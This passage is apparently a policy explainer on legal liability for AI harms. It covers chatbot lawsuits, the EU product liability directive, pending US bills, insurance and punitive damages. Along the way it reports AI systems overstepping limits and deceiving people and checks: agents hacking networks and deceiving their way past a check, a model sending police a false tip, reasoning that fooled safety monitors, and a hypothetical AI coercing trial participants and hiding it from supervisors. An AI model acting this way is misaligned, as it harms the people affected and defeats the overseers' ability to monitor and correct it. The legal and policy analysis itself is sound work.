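Developers rely heavily on models' written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but that reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads all of it. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems under attack were simulated.

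### One fault in every copy

Suppose a thousand hospitals each have their own diagnostician, and each diagnostician has a 1% chance of holding some dangerous misconception. About ten hospitals will have a problem, and colleagues who compare results may notice that those ten are unusual. If all the hospitals instead use one model with the same 1% chance, the expected number of affected hospitals is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are affected and a 1% chance that all thousand are affected at once. In that case, comparing hospitals would not reveal the problem, because they would all make the same mistake.

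A developer can correct every copy of a model on its own servers at once, while a profession may take years to persuade its members to abandon a bad technique. This advantage depends on the developer finding the fault early and on the correction working.

A long clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks, because a model may rarely meet the situations in which it would misbehave. Anthropic's first search found six runs with serious misconduct among about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. When researchers recreated the situation that had led to one of those runs, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in about 80% of attempts. Serious misconduct was rare in the transcripts mainly because the situation was rare, although the transcripts came from several models and so do not measure Mythos 5 alone.

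Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning. They had never included a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether its targets were real. The company has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

### Making AI agents pay

If an AI agent is hard to discipline because it has nothing to lose, the law could give it something to lose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold money, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.

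They start from the problem of identifying which AI did something. In their example, a homeowner lets an assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents arrive because one of these AIs has used a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the plan.

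In such a case, Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to connect each action to a responsible person, which they call thin identity. They also want it to be able to identify a lasting agent with coherent goals, which they call thick identity, so that a penalty lands on whatever made the decision. They think penalties for people will not be enough, and compare an AI agent with a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Better supervision by Walmart might sometimes prevent the rampage, but the employee knows his own plans and can prevent it by not carrying them out. Watching every decision an AI agent makes would likewise cost so much that there would be little point in using one.

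An A-corp would have to carry a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise only contracts and payments that bore it. Since the A-corp must have human owners, this would establish thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp have a reason to share control only with agents that share their goals. Agents that choose badly would lose their resources and disappear. The survivors would avoid harming people because paying damages would leave them less to spend on their goals. None of this requires an AI to be conscious or to feel guilt, so it offers an answer to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

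Thin identity seems useful whatever one thinks of the rest. If websites could ask an agent for a certificate showing who was responsible for it, the Philadelphia police might have been able to call Anthropic the same day. But the certificate covers only what an agent does openly in the A-corp's name. Breaking into a server requires no certificate, and an agent that expects a penalty has a reason not to show one. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect AIs facing liability to obscure who was involved.

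It is also doubtful that current agents respond to incentives in the way the proposal needs. They would have to foresee a legal penalty, recognise that it would hurt their goals and change their behaviour. The agents in July put enormous effort into deception to get past a check that did not exist. Claude gained nothing obvious from sending the police a false tip, so a threat to its budget might not have stopped it. Competition between A-corps would remove some badly run ones, but only after they had done harm, and it would favour those that broke the law undetected as well as those that obeyed it.

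Another objection is that an A-corp's owners could give it so little money that victims would have little to collect, although the owners could themselves be liable where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Only the developer can retrain a closed model, so a judgment against the A-corp would affect the model's design only if enough A-corps switched to a competitor. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime.

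The proposal also gives AI agents a permanent reason to accumulate wealth. Safety researchers usually consider it dangerous for AIs to pursue resources, but Arbel and colleagues hope to use that pursuit to control them. This might work while an A-corp is small and a court can freeze its account. A rich A-corp could hire lawyers and lobby for weaker penalties, as companies run by people already do.

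## How courts and legislatures are holding AI developers liable

Anyone harmed by an AI agent has to sue a person or a company, because no court can fine the agent itself. Most claimants allege negligence or a defective product. Judges developed the requirements for these claims in cases about barges, drugs and cars, and AI complicates each one.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability generally applies to products but not to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. An American appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because it did not regard the information in a book as a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use charts much as they use a compass. A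 chatbot resembles the chart in that people use it as a tool, and the book in that it gives them information.

The best-known ruling on chatbots came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge ruled that the app could be a product and that Garcia's claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. This distinction is clear for a missing age check but harder to apply when the chatbot's words did the harm, because designing a language model largely means influencing which words it will produce.

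Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, when she was deciding only whether the case could continue. Another possible defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). That is reasonable where the model composed the text itself, but a chatbot that merely quotes a web page is closer to what Congress meant to protect.

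Courts have disagreed about whether warning users that an AI can be wrong is enough to protect its developer from liability. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong. But *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users know they should check them.

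### What counts as a defect

Some courts ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works for a homework assistant that encourages a child to hurt himself, but people have no settled expectation of how often a chatbot may give wrong tax advice. Other courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and usually require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

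Suppose a developer could make its chatbot end any conversation in which the user seems to be in danger. The change would prevent 60 serious injuries a year, but it would also cut off 500,000 people who were writing fiction or looking for support. If a court values each injury at $5 million, the change prevents $300 million of harm, so it is worthwhile if the average interrupted conversation was worth less than $600 to the user. But some of the people looking for support might come to harm because the chatbot abandoned them, and a court would have to estimate that harm too.

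The claimant's task is harder if nobody knows how to remove the fault. Anthropic, for example, found no single cause of the bias that led one of its models to treat real computer systems as simulated. A claimant could still argue that the developer should have restricted the model or delayed its release. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that as an alternative design, because the argument amounts to saying that the product should not have been on sale.

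### What a developer should have foreseen

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

The law sometimes requires a professional to act on what a client reveals. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows her patients and has only a few dozen. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million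 people a week, far too many for its staff to assess individually.

The same figure makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it could not foresee such use. Under negligence law, the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the particular accident does not. A developer might therefore have a duty to design its chatbot for people in crisis even if it has no duty to identify each of them.

Developers of AI agents have warned that AI is hard to control, which weakens any argument that nobody could have predicted what an agent did. Platkin LLP quotes many of these warnings in its complaint against five companies. After the incidents of 2026, developers would find it especially hard to argue that hacking by an agent was unforeseeable.

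A victim might instead try to hold the developer liable for an AI agent's actions, as an employer is liable for an employee's torts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so the victim has to show that the company itself was at fault. If the company took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm, the victim cannot recover damages in negligence. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, therefore asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for such cases.

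### When the user did the harm

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI replied that he had misused ChatGPT by bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. His parents allege that it also encouraged him to hide his plans from them, which could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

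Courts have traditionally treated a person's free and deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation, but they make exceptions where the defendant should have guarded against that act. A psychiatric hospital, for instance, can be liable for leaving a suicidal patient unsupervised. Since the late 1960s, American courts have also held car makers responsible for designs that worsen crash injuries, even if the driver caused the crash. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's design could be partly responsible for a death even if the user was already in crisis.

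The claimant still has to show that the chatbot probably made a difference. Suppose that in a group of teenagers, ten in every 100,000 would come to serious harm in a year without a chatbot, and fifteen do with one. The chatbot caused five of the fifteen cases, or a third, so it probably made no difference in any given case. If these figures were the only evidence, all fifteen claimants would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the five injuries it caused. If 25 came to harm with a chatbot, it would have caused fifteen of the cases, or 60%. All 25 claimants could then win, and the developer would pay for ten injuries it did not cause.

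Courts face this difficulty in suits over drugs and chemicals, where nobody can see what happened in a particular patient's cells. A chat transcript is better evidence because it records what the chatbot told the user and often how the user responded. Lawyers also try to rule out other causes. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, says the police found no family or emotional explanation for his death. This makes the family's account more plausible but does not establish that ChatGPT caused his death.

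### Proving a fault that nobody can explain

Courts have long accepted that some accidents are themselves evidence of negligence. In the English case of *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say who had been careless, but the court reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of windows without negligence. American product law allows a similar inference, and the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would apply it to AI. A court could infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely due to other causes.

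This would help a customer threatened by a shop's chatbot, since working chatbots do not threaten people. It would help a misdiagnosed patient much less, because even careful doctors and good models make wrong diagnoses.

Claimants can also have an expert replay a conversation with the model. If the model gives dangerous advice in 400 of 1,000 replays with its memory of earlier chats switched on, and in ten of 1,000 with it switched off, the memory contributes to the dangerous advice, even if nobody can explain how. But the expert needs the same version of the model, with its original settings and hidden instructions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits against it, from ChatGPT in February 2026, so claimants can run this test only if the company kept a copy and a court orders access to it.

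### What discovery reveals

Lawyers can use test results and emails obtained in discovery to show that a developer knew about a danger in its model and released it anyway. That may be enough to prove negligence without explaining how the model works.

Discovery has already given litigants access to some of OpenAI's files. In Elon Musk's suit over the company's conversion from a charity, it revealed private diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In a copyright case brought by newspapers and authors, a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A sample of that size would be just as useful in an injury case. If a dangerous answer occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the sample should contain about 200 such answers.

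Claimants normally reach discovery only if the judge refuses to dismiss the case, and much of what they obtain stays confidential. Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but it may also reveal less about the company, because what managers knew is largely irrelevant. Discovery could also make companies less careful, because a developer that expects a jury to read its safety tests has some reason to run fewer. A court can discourage this by treating the lack of tests as evidence of negligence.

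### The American cases

The table separates what the plaintiffs allege from what has happened in court.

| Case | Main allegations | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and other families against Character.AI and Google | Chatbots contributed to suicides and other harm to young users | The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, without a finding of liability |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco | OpenAI designed GPT-4o defectively and released it negligently | Pending as a coordinated proceeding |
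| Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides | Pending since June 2026 |
| Eight states against OpenAI | The company made false claims of safety and misused children's data | Pending since October 2026 |
| Four advocacy groups against five AI developers | Building systems that the companies cannot control is an unfair business practice | Pending since November 2026 |

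The Character.AI settlement compensated families on private terms and without a trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused a death. The 2025 ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of what Garcia would have been allowed to prove.

California's coordinated proceeding brings similar suits before one judge, who can decide common questions once, such as which documents OpenAI must produce. Tech Justice Law expects its latest cases to be added. Stan counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI by June. Florida filed a complaint that month and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable, which would put pressure directly on the person who makes the decisions.

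On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages, so the eight suits should not count as eight independent investigations.

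A deception claim avoids many of the difficulties that opacity creates, because a state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew without establishing why ChatGPT gave a particular answer. But a company can respond to such a claim by promising less, which would not make the teenagers who use its chatbot any safer.

The November suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX asks for an injunction, a court order to change conduct, instead of damages. A private party can sue under California's unfair-competition law only if it has lost money or property, and the parties will probably dispute early on whether the groups meet this requirement. In 2023 the state's highest court held that an organisation can meet it by diverting staff and resources to counter the practice it objects to. If the groups win, the judge will have to decide what the developers must do,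 which requires far more technical knowledge than setting damages.

Lawyers in many of these cases are following the example of suits against social media companies, which according to Stan had produced $375 million in verdicts by June. In August Meta also reached a large settlement with state attorneys general. But a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

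### Whether lawsuits made chatbots safer

Character.AI announced new protections within a day of Garcia's suit in October 2024, including a message directing users to a suicide-prevention line. The suit almost certainly influenced when the company announced them, but the timing is weaker evidence that the suit caused the work, since engineers could not have built everything in a day and Garcia's son had died eight months earlier. In November 2025 the company stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced several suits, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, so nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed.

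OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued and introduced them within five weeks. This is probably the clearest case of a lawsuit speeding up a change. But in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users complaining. The flattery annoyed ordinary customers, while the dangers to a small number of teenagers were much less visible to them. Lawsuits may matter most for faults that ordinary customers are less likely to notice.

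### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has tried to solve the problem of proof through legislation. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date. Software counts as a product, including AI that runs on the maker's servers, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside commercial activity.

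Suppose a woman in Lisbon uses an AI app to calculate her insulin, and it recommends a dose that puts her in hospital. She has to prove a defect, her injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive helps her in several ways.

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets.
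2. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It does the same if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. If she proves a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

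The developer can rebut each presumption. The last one matters most for opaque systems, because the injured person is no longer the only one disadvantaged when a model is hard to explain. Courts may still disagree about what counts as excessively difficult.

The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it could not rely on this defence if an outside researcher had already published the flaw. The defence might succeed if a model misbehaves in a situation that no existing method would have led anyone to test.

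The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, and companies cannot claim. The Finnish man whose bank's system refused him a loan would receive no compensation under it, and neither would Hugging Face if OpenAI's agents had attacked it in Europe.

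Bad advice is a harder case, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to treat pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held under the old rules that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the developer would call it information and the injured person would call it a software fault. The second description seems better, since a chatbot exists to generate answers and a newspaper only carries them, but courts have not yet settled the question.

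A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, which could have included claims for discrimination and financial loss where national law allows them. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

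The European Parliament was divided. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the proposal, wanted to keep it and argued that dropping it would leave legal uncertainty that favoured large technology companies. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who worked on it for the consumer committee, thought it premature. But the proposal dealt with different losses from the new product rules, so waiting to see how those rules work made little sense. People whose losses fall outside the rules have to rely on 27 different national laws and whatever help each gives them in proving their case.

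### What Congress might change

The Trump administration has resisted new safety rules and prefers to rely on liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But it also reports that few precedents establish who pays when an agent goes wrong, or how careful a developer has to be. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) agrees that liability could work but argues that the law has to change first. The Institute for Law & AI has told senators that courts may respond slowly because they can rule only on the cases before them.

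Four proposals would each set a different rule. None is yet law.

| Proposal | Rule for developers | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley, 2025) | Liable for careless design or warnings, for broken promises about the product, and strictly for unreasonably dangerous defects | States may give stronger protection |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy, October 2026) | Liable for hacking by an agent if they knew or should have known it could hack and did not take reasonable precautions | State attorneys general could also bring cases |
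| CLAIM Act (Trahan's draft, October 2026) | Easier for people harmed by AI agents to sue | Not settled |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, September 2026) | Must design the most capable models to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block a release | Would override state AI laws |

The AI LEAD Act is the most detailed. It treats unexpected behaviours as part of a model's design, so a developer could not escape liability just by saying it never intended them. It covers financial loss, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress, so it is much broader than the European directive. It would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. If the developer were bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, a victim could sue the deployer, the business using the AI.

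Under the bill's strict liability rule, a developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care, but only if the claimant proved that the model was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill does not define those terms for strict liability. For claims of careless design, it normally requires that a safer alternative existed. If courts extended that requirement to strict liability, people harmed by faults that nobody can yet fix might still lose their cases.

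The Hawley and Murphy bill deals with a gap in criminal law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that hacking laws, which Congress wrote with human offenders in mind, may require proof of intent (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). When an agent breaks into a system against its developer's wishes, it may be that nobody intended the break-in. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make operators and developers liable in both civil and criminal courts. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly using an agent that will recklessly cause damage, and a developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions when it should have known what the agent could do.

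"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and prison is a severe penalty for negligence. The threat of prison would certainly get executives' attention, but it could also make their staff reluctant to look for dangerous abilities in their models, unless courts also punished deliberate ignorance.

Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. According to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It is meant to help people who never agreed to use the AI, such as the owner of a hacked website.

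The Senate draft is closer to licensing than to tort law. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue for a breach of the new duty or only the government could enforce it. If only the government could, the duty would not compensate victims.

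### Pre-emption and shields

Pre-emption is the displacement of state law by a federal law on the same subject. It matters for AI liability because most American tort law is state law. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Grande (2026), *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). States could still regulate how people use AI (Rozen (2026), *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*).

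Such a ban would probably not block ordinary negligence claims, because they do not single out AI, but it might block a state law that made frontier developers liable as manufacturers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a law of this kind for states to adopt. It would cancel contracts that shift a developer's liability onto its business customers, and bar developers from arguing in their defense that a model acted on its own.

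Federal law could pre-empt state AI rules without weakening liability. The policy writer Dean Ball drafted a statute that would stop states from passing precautionary AI rules for three years while reinforcing the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case (Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would create a federal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would pre-empt some state AI rules but let states enact stronger protections (Barnes & Thornburg (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

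Other proposals would protect particular groups from lawsuits. The RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would shield developers when a professional such as a doctor uses their product at work, except in cases of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The rationale is that the doctor can judge the tool's advice before acting on it. But a doctor may not notice an occasional error, and the shield would protect the only party able to correct the model. Pearson (2026) instead proposes shielding AI users from negligence claims, arguing that models are too complex and unpredictable for them to manage. That argument is more persuasive for a patient than for a bank that chooses to let an AI agent move its customers' money.

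The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) objects to private lawsuits and wants state officials to enforce the law instead of lawyers working for profit. Officials can choose cases by their importance to the public, but they have limited staff, and a family whose case they declined would have no other way to enforce the law.

### Whether liability slows innovation

Critics of wider liability fear that it will deter companies from building useful products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. But *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the office of Senator Hawley, one of the bill's sponsors, presents it as a way to make AI safer without stifling innovation. Neither side offers data on AI, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

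Around 1990 an implant for the jaw joint failed in many patients. Its manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared implants with other medical devices and found that patenting of implants fell by about 36%. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most suits like those against DuPont.

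A model developer could be in DuPont's position. Suppose it earns $20,000 a year from a small company whose tool diagnoses rare diseases, and the tool is worth $2 million a year to patients. If the developer expects the tool to cost it $30,000 a year in damages and legal fees, it will refuse medical customers unless they pay more. A small company might be able to pay an extra $10,000, but probably not if the risk is too uncertain to price.

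The comparison has limits because DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic and could do little to make a jaw implant safer, whereas an AI developer can test how its model answers medical questions and retrain it. Exempting DuPont from liability therefore did little to weaken deterrence, but exempting AI developers could weaken it much more. Patents also measure inventions rather than patient outcomes, and some of the implants that were never developed might have failed as Vitek's did.

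Liability can encourage innovation too. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals led to fewer patents on medical devices, presumably because providers had less reason to buy equipment that prevents accidents. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that research spending rose with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, but fell when they were very high. This suggests that the amount and predictability of liability matter more than whether it exists. It also supports settling the law soon, because uncertainty discourages even careful developers.

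A more political objection concerns competition with China. At the September hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst said the United States must not fall behind. Liability for harm in America need not favour Chinese companies, since it can apply to any developer that sells there. The AI LEAD Act would also require foreign developers to appoint an American representative to receive lawsuits. The objection is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because there may be no company that a victim can sue in an American court. It also has some force in foreign markets, where an American developer that spends more on safety competes with rivals that do not.

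Developers also object to paying for what criminals do with their products. Suing a chatbot's developer because a fraudster used it to write convincing letters may seem like suing the maker of his printer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That is the fraudster in the case of the letters, but it may well be the developer when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers on a stranger's instructions, because the developer can monitor what its agents do and cut off the account. Making developers pay for every misuse would also discourage harmless uses, but exempting them completely would remove their reason to prevent the misuse they can see.

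## Harms larger than a developer can pay

A court can hold a developer liable for a disaster, but the victims can collect only what the developer and its insurers have. This limit weakens the developer's incentive to prevent one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone who owns $30,000. He would lose $30,000 whether an accident made him liable for $30,000 or $100,000. A provider is judgment-proof if it could be liable for more than its assets and insurance would cover, so even a very large company can be judgment-proof if it can do enough damage.

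The monitoring in the earlier example costs a hospital $40,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 million accident from 1% to 0.4%. Under strict liability, a hospital that can pay in full saves $60,000 a year in expected liability by buying it. A hospital with only $3 million in assets and no insurance can lose at most that amount, so the monitoring saves it only 0.6% of $3 million, or $18,000 a year. Because this is less than the monitoring costs, the hospital doesn't buy it, even though it would benefit patients just as much.

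Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a provider that takes due care is not liable. The monitoring then saves the hospital 1% of its assets, so it is worth buying for any hospital with more than $4 million. Under strict liability it saves only 0.6%, so a hospital needs about $6.7 million before it will buy the monitoring. A hospital with $3 million won't buy it under either rule.

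Judgment-proof companies also do too many dangerous things. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose only its $100 million. AI developers are much richer, but the harms could be larger too. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, estimates that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion. The largest technology companies could pay for another NotPetya, but nobody could pay for a pandemic that began with a model's advice to a terrorist. A developer's share price is also a poor guide to what it could pay, because the shares would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

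### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can cover the gap between what a provider owns and what it may owe, but judgment-proof providers have little reason to buy it. Full insurance for the hospital with monitoring would cost $40,000 a year (0.4% of $10 million) if the insurer charged only what it expected to pay out. Without insurance, the hospital expects to lose $12,000 a year (0.4% of its $3 million). The other $28,000 would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on patients.

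The law could require the hospital to carry liability insurance. The effect on patient safety depends on whether the insurer can see what precautions the hospital takes. The table assumes strict liability.

| Hospital with $3 million | Yearly saving from the monitoring | Does it buy the monitoring for $40,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $18,000 | No |
| Compulsory full cover, and the insurer charges less if it sees the monitoring | $60,000 | Yes |
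| Compulsory full cover, and the insurer cannot tell | $0 | No |

In the last case, compulsory insurance can make matters worse. A hospital with $7 million would have bought the monitoring to protect its own money, but it has no reason to if an insurer pays for every accident and charges the same premium with or without the monitoring. Shavell thinks insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its operators. An insurer could confirm that an AI developer had installed software to monitor its models, but it would have more trouble finding out whether staff ran the software on every test. OpenAI did not run its monitoring on every test before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

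Requiring insurance or minimum assets can also exclude people who should be allowed to take part in an activity. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage, but with so low a probability that the expected harm is only $100,000. A rule that its owner must have $2 million would exclude a small firm willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) returns to this problem in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

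### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

Insurance is also limited. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, the largest policies cover up to around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. Weil calls larger risks uninsurable. They include human extinction, after which there would be nobody to sue, and disasters that would stop the courts from working.

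Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that courts should impose strict liability for the creation of powerful and poorly understood AI systems, as they already do for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Weil also wants developers to carry insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models' capabilities are. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release it only after persuading an insurer to sell it enough cover at a price it could afford, or investors to put up the money instead.

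Punitive damages are meant to deal with harms that insurance cannot cover. If a model does a small amount of harm but could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the harm and for the risk it took. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe was $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

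The usual economic argument for punitive damages is that some victims never sue. Here, every victim of the drug trial may have sued, and the extra damages instead account for the people a catastrophe would have harmed, had it happened.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages S for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

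N is the expected uninsurable harm, which is $2 billion in the example. CP is the harm this plaintiff suffered, and CT is all the harm from the system that courts can expect to compensate, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how much precautions against her kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halved such injuries would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce it by only a tenth. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable injuries.

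Suppose the system caused $100,000 of harm to each of 200 participants, 100 by deceiving them and 100 by giving them the wrong dose through careless arithmetic. Preventing deception would do far more to prevent a catastrophe than improving the arithmetic would.

| | Deceived participants | Participants given the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to each | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of all compensable harm | 1/200 | 1/200 |
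| Connection to the catastrophe (EP) | 1 | 0.2 |
| EP divided by the average of 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Punitive damages for each | $16.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Punitive damages for the group | $1.67 billion | $0.33 billion |

The total is still $2 billion, but five-sixths of it goes to the people the system deceived. The developer therefore has the most reason to prevent the failures that could lead to worse harm.

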